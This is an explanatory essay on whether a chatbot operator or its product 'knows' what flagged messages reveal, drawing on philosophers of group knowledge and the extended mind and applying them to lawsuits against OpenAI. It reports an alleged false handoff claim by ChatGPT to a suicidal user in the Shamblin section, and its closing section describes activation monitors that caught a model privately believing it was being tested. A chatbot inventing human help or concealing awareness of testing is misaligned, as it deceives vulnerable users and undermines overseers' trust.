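Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for the step from distributed knowledge to knowledge held by at least one member. Their example is deadlock, in which several programs are each waiting for another to finish and none can continue. Each program may have only the information that it is waiting. The network then has distributed knowledge of the deadlock, but no component knows of it. A detection program discovers the deadlock by collecting the information from each program.

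In an integrated chatbot product, a comparable program would run over memory entries and flags. If ChatGPT's memory contained Adam Raine's age, as his parents allege, and its classifier flagged his messages as he sent them, such a program could have identified that a 16-year-old was repeatedly writing about suicide. This supports an argument about what OpenAI could have built, and perhaps about what the law should treat the company as having known, but it does not show that the program existed or that anyone combined the age and the flags by hand. GPT-4o may have had both his age and his repeated writing about suicide in one conversation, in which case the flags were not needed to connect them.

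Some philosophers hold that a group can itself know something, but they require much more for this than scattered information, which is all that distributed knowledge requires. A product had distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with access to every component could have concluded it, even if no component or employee ever did.

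## When a group or a system counts as a knower

When people say that a company knew about a defect, or that a crew knew their ship's position, they usually mean that the group itself knew, not just that somebody could have worked it out from scattered records. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be literally true and what would make them true.

In the opening example, a man's flagged message stayed in a log that no employee read. Did the product, or its operator, know that he had written about hurting himself? Even if the operator knew this, it might not have known that he was in danger, because a single flag seldom justifies believing that the writer is at risk.

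### Adding up what the members believe

On a *summative account*, what a group knows or believes depends only on what its members know or believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits a simple version to Anthony Quinton, who held that a group believes something if and only if all, or almost all, of its members do. In his example, the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions if all or most industrial workers are. The account appeals to philosophers who are suspicious of group minds, because it requires nothing beyond individual people.

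A group may not believe something even if every member does. A review of the philosopher Alexander Bird's *Knowing Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions his example of the emperor's new clothes. Everyone knows that the emperor is naked, but Bird holds that there is no social knowledge of it. A safety team could be in the same position if each member had privately read a troubling chat and assumed that the others had not. Shokri proposes an account that would handle such cases, in which a sufficient majority must believe the claim in light of considerations that belong to the group, and must also believe that the majority believes it.

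In the example, nobody at the company had any belief about the man's message, so there are no beliefs to add up and the operator did not know. Under the simple account, the operator still would not know if one reviewer had read the chat, since one employee among thousands is not most of them. That seems wrong, because people reasonably say that a hospital knows about a patient's allergy when only his nurse and doctor do. Requiring "enough" members instead of "most" avoids the problem, but someone then has to say which members matter.

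### Committing to a view together

Margaret Gilbert objected that people often ascribe a belief to a group without assuming that most of its members hold it. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she proposed a "joint acceptance" model, which she later developed into one based on joint commitment. On the later account, a group believes something if and only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. They must act together like a single believer, and they all know this. Any of them may rebuke a member who doesn't comply.

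In one of Gilbert's examples, the members of a poetry discussion group let a reading of a poem stand as the group's view, though some of them privately prefer another. A member who then flatly contradicts that reading in the group's name can expect the others to object.

The main objection to Gilbert's account is that it describes a policy and not a belief. K. Brad Wray argues that it is really about what groups *accept*. Lackey points out that people can commit themselves to a claim for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, a company's staff might agree to maintain that its product is safe because a lawyer advised them to. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces the problem to Gilbert's description of joint commitment as a commitment to "doing something as a body", and explores a different understanding of the commitment that would avoid this problem.

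The operator's staff had made no commitment about the man's message, because none of them had heard of it. If they had committed in advance, through a standing policy, to treating every flagged message as genuine, one could argue that the commitment covered his. But OpenAI tells developers to treat the public classifier's scores as signals for their own policies, which is much weaker than agreeing to believe them.

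### Groups as agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organized groups are agents in their own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and a capacity to act on those goals in line with its representations. Firms, courts and governments can satisfy all three conditions.

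List argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them, as they did when modelling the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. He holds that if an explanation requires a property, people have provisional grounds for thinking that the property is real. This is his reply to the suggestion that a sentence such as "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for the intentions of the company's managers or shareholders.

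The *discursive dilemma* gives a further reason not to equate a group's judgment with its members' judgments. Suppose an operator has three reviewers decide whether to alert a user's emergency contact. The rule is to send an alert if and only if the user's message is sincere and the danger is current.

| | Is the message sincere? | Is the danger current? | Is an alert due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
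| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for an alert and still rejects the alert, which is inconsistent. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem for courts in 1986, and List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgments can satisfy a certain set of seemingly reasonable requirements.

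The panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and applying the rule to answer the third. It then concludes that an alert is due, although two of its three reviewers disagree. Suppose that an alert also requires a third condition, that nobody is already helping the user, and that each reviewer rejects a different condition. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel concludes that an alert is due even though no reviewer believes it.

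Such a conclusion would hardly be knowledge. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the reviewers' errors are independent, and both answers to each question were equally likely beforehand. A two-to-one vote then makes the majority answer 80% probable, which is no better than one reviewer's opinion. If the three questions are also unrelated, the chance that all three majority answers are correct is only about 51%. A group can therefore reach a judgment that none of its members holds, but the split votes that make this possible also weaken the support for that judgment.

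A company such as OpenAI easily meets List's conditions for being an agent, but that doesn't make every record on its servers one of its beliefs. An agent acts on its beliefs, and nothing the operator did in the example depended on the flag. List discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether ascribing beliefs and goals to something helps people predict its behaviour. Anyone who assumed that the operator knew about the message and wanted to protect the man would have predicted a helpline number or a review, but neither happened. The test isn't conclusive, since an operator that knew and didn't care would have behaved the same way, but it doesn't support the claim that the operator knew.

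### Knowledge that no living member has

Bird goes further than List and Pettit, whose groups form their judgments from those of their members. On his account, a group can know something that no member is aware of. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* describes two of Bird's cases. Dr Q, a recluse, dies without showing her results to anyone. Dr N publishes hers in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets them. Bird holds that the scientific community never knew Dr Q's results but still knows Dr N's, because a scientist who needs Dr N's results can find them.

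Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, list three features that Bird requires of a group that can know things:

- It characteristically produces propositions, as scientists do in journal articles.
- It has mechanisms, such as peer review, whose function is to make those propositions more likely to be true.
- The propositions feed into the group's actions or its further thinking.

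Lackey's reconstruction of the account also requires the proposition to be true and accessible to the members who need it. Bird also expects the group's work to be integrated. Pharr writes in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* that Bird's primary example is the community of semiconductor physicists, which Bird considers integrated enough to qualify as a knower.

This account comes closest to crediting the operator with knowledge of the man's message. The classifier assigned the message to a category, which amounts to a proposition about it, and engineers had trained the classifier to get such propositions right. Authorized staff could have opened the log, so the operator knew if access is enough. The third feature is the obstacle, because the flag did not affect any decision. An operator that adds each flag to an automated history of the account, as OpenAI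 does with policy violations, comes a little closer, though it still lacks the third feature if that history affects nothing.

### Lackey's objections

Jennifer Lackey argues that Bird's account separates knowledge from action. She relies on the principle that whoever knows something can rationally act on it. In one of her cases, the 47 members of a United Nations population commission each enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and sends the result straight to a newspaper without any member being aware of it. Lackey says that if the members then had to vote on more funding for programs that serve Latinos, they would vote no because they would have no evidence of the increase. She doubts that the automatic message is an action of the commission, and compares it to an elevator door opening.

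Hiller and Randall answer that individuals also fail to use what they know when caught off guard. The commission could decide in advance to vote for the funding if the computer finds an increase, and an intern who has never seen the data could press the button. The commission would then act on the computer's result. Povich similarly distinguishes acting *on* a piece of knowledge from doing something that merely happens to fit it. He imagines software that finds Dr N's forgotten paper, checks its statistics and passes the result to a second program, which recommends a drug. A scientist clicks "approve" without having heard of the result.

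Both replies succeed by connecting the stored information to a decision. They don't support the claim that a group knows something when this connection is missing, as it is with the unread flag.

Lackey's other main objection is that Bird's account cannot distinguish a group that knew something from one that should have known it. In her example, one police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another, the boy's neighbor, knows which T-shirt he was wearing. A third has seen a boy of that age in the same kind of T-shirt, walking with a man. Anyone who put these facts together would conclude that the third officer had probably seen the missing boy, but nobody puts them together. Lackey takes Bird's account to imply that the police department knows it anyway, which seems wrong.

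Hiller and Randall agree that the department does not know, and conclude that access to information isn't enough for group knowledge. They then change the case so that each officer files a report to a central computer, which combines the reports, switches on a light and prints the result. They argue that the department now does know, even if a clerk hands the printout to the mayor without reading it, and that it would be at fault if it did nothing. If the computer breaks down and nobody notices, the department does not know, although every officer has the same beliefs as before.

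They also argue that access isn't necessary. In their example, a thousand people each memorize a different thousand digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists their names in order. The society might be said to know the first million digits, which no member could memorize alone. If someone destroys the sheet, the society loses this knowledge at once, even if no member notices.

Hiller and Randall hold that a group knows something only if it has a properly working structure for obtaining that kind of information. They contrast a scientific journal with a police archive. Because scientists created journals and indexes so that later researchers could retrieve old results, science can know what a forgotten article reports. A police department does not know about a clue in an archive that officers open only when a case requires it, even if the clue is just as easy to find.

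An operator's log is like the archive if staff open it only to investigate abuse or answer a court order. On this account, the operator in the example did not know about the man's message. If working software had put every self-harm flag in a queue for reviewers, Hiller and Randall would have reason to say that the operator knew even on a night when no reviewer looked at the queue, just as the police department knew when nobody read the printout.

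An operator could therefore avoid knowing things by not building the queue. Hiller and Randall's answer to the original police case applies here too. An auditor could hold the department responsible for failing to combine its officers' information. Blame for not knowing differs from blame for knowing and doing nothing, and it is closer to constructive knowledge.

In one objection to Bird's account, Lackey supposes that scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's result. She argues that their belief would undermine the community's supposed knowledge. She finds it arbitrary that, on Bird's account, members' minds could destroy group knowledge but were not needed to create it. Povich replies that the published result might instead undermine the scientists' belief, because looking up old results is a reliable method they could have used. This reply depends on how good the records are. A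 peer-reviewed article might well outweigh a widespread mistake, but a single self-harm flag would not outweigh the judgment of a reviewer who had read the whole chat and concluded that the user was writing a novel.

### Lackey's own account

Lackey instead focuses on a group's *operative members*, the people responsible for what it believes, such as a corporation's board of directors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a group believes a claim only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, when combined, are not seriously incoherent. For the belief to be justified, their total evidence would also have to make the claim sufficiently probable if they shared everything relevant and discussed it rationally, as their duties require.

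This avoids the hospital problem, because the nurse and the doctor are responsible for the patient's care and the accountants are not. For a decision about alerting someone's emergency contact, an operator's trained reviewers are more plausible operative members than its board. If the operator had assigned the man's case to a single reviewer, her well-founded belief might have been enough for the operator to know. In the example nobody read the message, so the operator did not know, though Lackey can still say that it should have known.

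Hiller and Randall object that a device can do an operative member's job, which is to collect information and settle what the group does with it. Lackey could answer, as she did about the population commission, that an automatic step is no more the group's doing than an elevator door is. That comparison seems hasty when a company has chosen, tested and come to rely on a rule. When payroll software pays the staff with no one attending to it that day, people still say that the company paid them. But paying is something a company does, and it is less obvious that a company can believe something in the same way. Neither side has a decisive argument on this.

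### Instruments as parts of the system

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied how crews of US Navy ships navigate. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and report the bearings by telephone to the pilothouse, where the navigator draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. No single person could do all this in the time available. Hutchins argues that the team has cognitive properties that differ from those of its members. He also counts the instruments and the chart as parts of the cognitive system, since some of the work takes place on the chart and not in anyone's head.

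Hiller and Randall cite this crew as a group that knows the ship's location when no sailor does. Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, says instead that the navigator, and perhaps his assistant, know the location before they tell the others. If Giere is right, the case shows that a crew can find out what no member could find out alone, but not that it can know something no member knows. Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, reports that some philosophers conclude from such work that what an individual knows can depend on what a collective knows. The navigator, for instance, relies on other sailors for every bearing.

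Giere accepts that cognition can extend across people and instruments. He gives the simpler example of multiplying two three-digit numbers with pencil and paper, which the person and the written figures do together. But he thinks scientists can speak of cognition in a system without crediting the system with a mind, and that the individuals in it can come to know the result in the ordinary sense. For reporting a result without naming a knower, he suggests wording such as "these scientific experiments indicate that *p*". In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, he likewise restricts agency to the human parts of such systems.

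Giere argues that a part of a cognitive system must influence the *particular* result in a relevant way. This is his reply to the objection that a system that includes instruments may have no boundary. For example, a physics laboratory in Indiana needs electricity from a power station that burns Montana coal, so the Montana mines might seem to be part of the laboratory's cognitive system. Giere's criterion excludes them because the electricity only makes it possible to get any result at all. A computer in Montana that processed the laboratory's data would be part of the system.

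By this test, the classifier that raised the unread flag was not part of the system that produced the reply, even though the operator sells the classifier and the generator as one product. Its score did not affect the generator's reply, so it belonged at most to a separate monitoring system. On Giere's view, that system detected self-harm content and stored the result, but nobody knew about the content because no person learned of the result.

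### The Chinese room

The best-known dispute over whether a whole can have something its parts lack is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows rules about the shapes of the symbols to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running such a program.

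Defenders of the *systems reply* grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the steps in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His critics respond that a system running inside a man's head may still understand something he doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this.

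Someone who accepts the systems reply may want to extend it to a chatbot product. The extension is most plausible for a generator with a conversation in its context, because the weights, software and text together produce its answers, as the man, rules and notes do in the Chinese room. It is much less plausible for the unread flag. Removing the rulebook from the room would stop the answers, but the user in the example would have received the same reply if the operator had switched off the classifier and the log. Even a defender of the systems reply therefore has no reason to say that the whole product knew something *because* of that flag.

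### When most of the members are devices

Quinton's and Gilbert's accounts are about members who can believe things or commit themselves, and a log can do neither. If classifiers, logs and routing rules counted as members, most of the group's members would have no beliefs, so on the simple summative account the group could never know anything, even something every employee knew. Counting only the people avoids this absurd result, but the group is then the operator's staff, and the product is no longer a possible knower.

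List and Pettit's reasoning about votes also applies to classifiers. Three classifiers that vote on two premises can produce the same contradictory majority as three reviewers, and the same change of procedure removes it. Whether the result is anyone's belief depends on whether the classifiers are part of an agent. List thinks that an artificial system can be an agent without human members, and he describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. But he notes that people *constitute* a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and put it into operation. The operator and its product are therefore separate candidates for knowledge, so evidence that one of them knew something is not automatically evidence about the other.

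A product that kept one record of each user, had the goal of protecting them and acted on both could satisfy List's conditions by itself. The stack in the example does not, at least with respect to the flag, because the classifier's result did not affect what the generator wrote. List suggests that more limited systems might be best viewed as advanced tools.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) covers the related question of when it makes sense to view a group of agents as one collective agent. Part of the motivation is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. The question fits a team of AI agents better than this stack, in which the generator is the only program with much claim to be an agent.

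Bird's account and Hiller and Randall's handle devices best, because they allow a group's structure to include them. Hiller and Randall consider whether the police computer is a member of the department. They find it hard to believe that something like a printout could be a member, though they admit that the line between agents and other things is hard to draw. Whether or not the computer is a member, the knower is still a group that people created for a purpose. For a chatbot, that group is the operator, and the product is part of the structure through which the operator may come to know things.

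Hiller and Randall hold that a group's purpose affects what it knows. In one of their examples, a basketball team and a chess club have the same members, who all know a certain chess opening. The chess club knows the opening and the basketball team does not, they argue, because only the club exists to deal with such things. By the same reasoning, a flag that an operator uses only to enforce its content rules would not give the operator knowledge of who needs help. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's production software flagged his messages. Even if it did, the flags alone would not show on this account that the company knew he was at risk, because OpenAI's 2025 description of human review did not cover self-harm.

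The generator's replies to him support such a claim better. Both sides agree that some of them pointed him toward help, as OpenAI says it had trained its models to do, so a system built to respond to distress apparently did so. On Hiller and Randall's account, this could support the claim that OpenAI knew, through GPT-4o, that a user was expressing suicidal thoughts, although no employee was aware of it. But they also require the structure to be working properly, and the harmful replies that the Raines allege suggest that it was not. Gilbert, Lackey and Giere would reject the claim anyway, because no person at OpenAI had formed a view about him.

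### The verdicts compared

In the case of the unread flag, the operator knows about the man's message only on the most generous version of Bird's account, in which access to information is enough for knowledge.

| Account | Did anyone know about the message? | Possible knower | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinton | No | The operator's staff | Most of the staff learning of it |
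| Gilbert | No | The staff as a body | A joint commitment that covers the message |
| List and Pettit | No | The operator, or a much more integrated product | The flag guiding what the operator or the product does |
| Bird, if access is enough | Yes | The operator | Staff having no access to the log |
| Hiller and Randall | No, if the log is only an archive | The operator, including its devices | A working process that collects flags for use in decisions |
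| Lackey | No, though perhaps someone should have | The operator, through its operative members | A responsible reviewer reading the message and believing it |
| Hutchins | The system detected it, which may not be knowing | People and instruments together | The flag becoming part of the team's work |
| Giere | No | Individual employees | Any employee learning of it |
| Systems reply to Searle | The flag gives no reason to say so | The whole product | The flag affecting the replies |

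## Whether a warning reaches the component that must act

On most of those accounts, the operator would have a better claim to know about the man's message if his flag had guided a decision. The flag had no *uptake*, meaning that its signal never became available to another component in a way that affected that component's behavior. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers drew a similar distinction for one man and his notebook, and their conditions are a useful starting point for a product with many records and several possible readers.

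### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked there, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

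Clark and Chalmers count a written record as part of somebody's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he reads without checking it. They also mention that he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but they doubt that this is essential. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark keeps only the conditions of regular use, easy access and automatic trust. In his view, a book in his home library fails them, and so does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe what they find on Google. Other people usually fail too, though Clark and Chalmers allow exceptions, such as a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat. The conditions are matters of degree, so some cases may have no clear answer.

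A common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark replies that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory holds the address, and that Otto uses his notebook just as automatically. The two-step description does fit an operator's staff, who believe that a user's messages are in the log but would have to open it before they believed anything about what he wrote. Otto's constant use of his notebook distinguishes it from a telephone directory that its owner seldom opens.

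### A log, a memory and a queue

A record can only be somebody's notebook, so each record in a product has to be paired with a possible reader.

| Record and reader | Consulted when relevant | Easy to reach | Trusted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook, for Otto | Nearly always | Yes | Yes |
| Moderation log, for the operator's staff | Rarely | Yes, with permission | No |
| Stored memory, for the generator | When other software selects it | Yes, once it is in the context | Apparently |
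| Review queue, for a reviewer | Yes, if checking it is her job | Yes | No |

The log does worst. Staff may open it only for a few permitted reasons, which never arise for most users. A program that adds each flag to an account's history and issues warnings reads the log regularly, so the log is more like that program's notebook than the staff's, but the program uses it only to enforce rules.

Stored memory comes closer, because the generator can use a note in its context without searching for it, but the generator does not choose the note. It is like an Otto whose assistant tears a few pages out of his notebook before each errand and hands them to him. If the assistant leaves out the page about the museum, Otto has no belief about the address that could guide him that day. It also matters what the system stores in the first place. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate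 who died by suicide in July 2025, allege in *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc.* that by late 2024 ChatGPT was saving "random snapshots" of who he was to use in later conversations. A memory built that way could include a user's taste in cocktails but omit his depression.

The review queue meets the conditions of regular use and easy access, but not automatic trust. Reviewers shouldn't trust its flags automatically. If only about one flagged user in eight is at risk, as in the earlier illustration, a reviewer who believed every flag would usually be wrong. Her job is to read the conversation and decide for herself whether the user is at risk.

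Automatic trust may be the wrong condition for counting even ordinary memory as part of the mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes Dotto, a normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always correct. His recall is surely part of his mind, so automatic trust can't be necessary. For a warning, it is enough that the recipient takes it seriously.

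Uptake therefore keeps the idea that a record must be in use, and drops the demand for trust. A component or person takes up a signal if:

- the signal arrives in a usable form before the recipient has to act, and
- the recipient would have acted or deliberated differently without it.

A reviewer who reads a chat carefully only because it was flagged has taken up the flag, even if she decides to do nothing, whereas a program that receives a score and discards it has not taken up the score.

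An incorrect flag can mislead a reviewer who takes it up. Even when the flag is correct, the reviewer still needs a justified belief to know that a user is in danger. The test identifies which records could have contributed to such knowledge at the time, and where in the chain a warning stopped.

### The objection from the pencil

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is inferring that something is part of a mind because it is connected to one in the right way. Nerve cells are connected to a muscle and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. In *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Aizawa repeats an example from their earlier work, in which the heart and blood vessels affect how the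 kidneys filter blood, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys.

This objection applies to a chatbot product. Even if a classifier's flag changes the generator's reply, the classifier did the detecting. The connection between them does not by itself mean that the generator also detected what the classifier flagged.

Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that makes a process a case of thinking. They propose that thinking involves *non-derived content*, which is content whose meaning does not come from a convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, but people cannot make a group of neurons stand for a restaurant in Philadelphia by agreeing that it should. A category label such as "self-harm intent" clearly has derived content, since OpenAI chose what it covers. It is less clear whether the content of the generator's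 activations is derived, because training produced them and no engineer assigned each pattern a meaning. Even if their content is non-derived, Adams and Aizawa would not have to count them as thoughts, because they also require the right kind of causal process. They argue that brains process information differently from devices such as DVD players and phones.

Clark answers that people can think with conventional symbols, for example by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention gives the circles on paper their meaning, which does not settle how a mental image gets its meaning. Clark's better example is Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. Few people would deny that this store was part of a Martian's memory, even though the words have conventional meanings. Clark also suspects that the processes inside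 a human head are so varied that external ones would differ from them no more than they differ from one another.

In a passage Aizawa quotes, Clark calls it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a single part, such as a pencil or a neuron, is cognitive by itself. Aizawa responds by asking whether it is really unintelligible to think that the brain's left hemisphere is cognitive. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to mutual misunderstanding, though he thinks there are also some real disagreements underneath.

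Adams and Aizawa are right that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it, though the Martian example suggests that requiring non-derived content is too strict. Uptake does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation and correctly concludes that the user is in danger knows it, whether or not the queue was part of her mind. The dispute matters only for the stronger claim that an operator knows what its records contain while nobody is reading them. Clark's own conditions give little support to that claim when staff rarely open the log.

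### Shamblin and the announced handoff

The Shamblins allege that the generator wrote to Zane that a human was taking over the conversation, but that no human did. If so, the sentence only looked like a report from another part of the product.

A sentence is a report from the review team only if the team's actions, or a record of them, helped produce it. A generator can write "a person is taking over" without any such cause, because the words suit a conversation about a crisis and human support workers write similar things. OpenAI may have had no way to hand the conversation to a person. A month after Zane died, the company described human review only for users who planned to harm others.

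Zane had told ChatGPT in early June that he had been depressed, so the generator had received that information in his own words. The announcement is not evidence that any employee had received it. It could also do harm, because a user who believes that a trained person is on the way has less reason to call one. An investigator who finds such a line in a transcript should not count it as a sign of human review without a queue entry or a record of someone opening the chat. The same caution applies when a generator assures a user that nobody else can see the conversation.

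An operator could make these statements reliable by letting the generator announce a handoff only after a reviewer has accepted the case, and by putting that acceptance in the generator's context. The user's belief that a person is coming would then be based on the reviewer's acceptance.

### Doe and the restored account

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) concerns a warning that did lead to action, which OpenAI then reversed. The plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. She does not have his chat logs, but she knows about his dealings with OpenAI because he blind-copied her on the emails.

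According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account on about August 28, 2025. He appealed, and OpenAI replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and upheld the decision. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, and restored it. Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team decided to restore access after reviewing an account that contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion".

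The evidence for that allegation is weaker than it first appears. The emails Doe quotes do not identify who or what restored the account. The titles come from a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost four weeks after the restoration. Elsewhere she cites them as a sign that he was still using ChatGPT for violent subjects. Those conversations may not have existed yet for a reviewer to read in August.

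If a person restored the account, she had considered the flag, since it was the reason for the review. She may have judged it correctly. The man was using ChatGPT to write what he called scientific papers about breathing, including one on a claimed 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night, and a weapons classifier might wrongly flag such material. A reviewer who had to decide only whether the account involved mass-casualty weapons could correctly answer no without considering whether its owner was a danger to a particular woman.

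More specific warnings came later by other routes. Within days, the man emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team a link to a ChatGPT-generated report that scored Doe's behaviour and gave her full name. The team's reply on August 31 dealt with his trouble logging in. In November, Doe wrote to the company, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. A reply from the support address called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. He was arrested in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

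Whoever read Doe's email could learn that a woman had accused a named user of stalking her, information that no weapons flag could have contained. Doe counts three separate signals that OpenAI had received by then, but the emails do not show that any one person saw all of them. The company may have had distributed knowledge of a pattern that no employee had recognized. Scattered information is a weaker excuse in the case of her own email, which contained the accusation, the man's name and the request.

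### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, before dying by suicide. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs, including students and staff from the school, were filing 30 lawsuits against OpenAI, after seven by victims' families. The province sued three weeks later. Citing the Guardian, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) states that OpenAI first flagged the shooter's conversations in June 2025 and did not alert the police. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police but were overruled by Altman and other leaders, citing whistleblowers who spoke to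 the Wall Street Journal.

If the allegation is correct, the warning got much further than it did in the opening example. A flag led employees to examine the conversations, and the view they formed reached people with the authority to call the police. Since the information got through at every stage inside the company, any failure lay in the decision.

The employees could know that a user had written about gun violence and justifiably believe that she might be dangerous. Nobody could have known in June that she would attack a school the following February, unless the chats were far more specific than the public accounts suggest. The leaders may have known less than the employees if they received only a summary. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs can be stored in another person, such as a secretary, but only where there is a high degree of trust. Leaders who overrule their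 employees' recommendation are not treating the employees' judgment as their own, so the employees' belief would not automatically count as theirs.

Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province argues "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the tragedy. A call would have put the company in contact with the police, but preventing the tragedy would also have depended on what OpenAI told them and what officers did with that information over the next eight months.

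### Designs that pass a warning on

By late 2026, OpenAI's pages described several ways a sign of distress could be passed on from the component that detected it. They differ in who or what receives the warning.

*Routing* changes which model answers. OpenAI announced a plan to route sensitive conversations to safer models and reported a month later that it was doing so. The software that selects the model uses the signal that a conversation is sensitive, but the new model may never receive that signal. OpenAI's announcement did not specify whether the reason for the switch is added to the new model's context. The new model may give a better answer simply because it is better at such conversations, so a more careful reply after a switch is weak evidence that it received any warning.

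The crisis banners in ChatGPT and Claude appear on the user's screen. Users already know how they feel, so they learn only that a system has detected something and that help exists. That may be exactly what they need, but nobody else is informed. If the banner's text isn't included in the context, the generator cannot report on it either. A user who asks "why did you show me that number?" might then get an invented explanation, much like the handoff in the Shamblin case.

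OpenAI's *safety summaries* do reach the generator, and they give it more information than a score would. OpenAI reported that replies in its tests were safer with the summaries than without them. This is the kind of evidence needed to establish uptake, because it shows that the summaries affected what the generator wrote. It does not show that the summaries were accurate, and a mistaken one could affect later chats just as strongly.

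*Alerts to parents and trusted contacts* take the warning outside the company. In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised to notify parents when the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. A reviewer reads the conversation before an alert goes to an adult's trusted contact, and can then justifiably believe that the user may be at risk. A parent or friend who gets an alert can knock on the user's door and ask, which nobody at OpenAI can easily do. They also know things that no message contains, such as whether the user has just lost his job or is spending the weekend with his brother, so a vague alert can lead to firmer knowledge than a detailed log.

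These alerts have gaps too. They require the user to have named a contact and the classifier to detect something. The conversation goes to reviewers only after the product has told the user that it may notify the contact, so it may never reach them if the user stops typing at that point. Adam Raine died before any of these features existed, so they aren't evidence of what anyone at OpenAI could have learned about him in April 2025.

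### Monitors that read the generator's internal activity

All of these designs begin with text that a user or a generator wrote. A newer kind of monitor inspects the generator's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such monitors because capable models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so a monitor that only reads text may miss more of it. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

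*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which pushes the first model to write informative descriptions. These can include traits of a user that the model being studied could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. They also revealed cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that somebody was testing it.

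Anthropic says these monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, and Lindsey does not present them as detectors of suicide risk. But a tool that can recover a user's occupation might also recover an estimate of his state of mind. Suppose a generator answers a question about dinner cheerfully, as usual, while the monitor's description of the generator's activations reads "the user is probably suicidal". Whose knowledge would that be?

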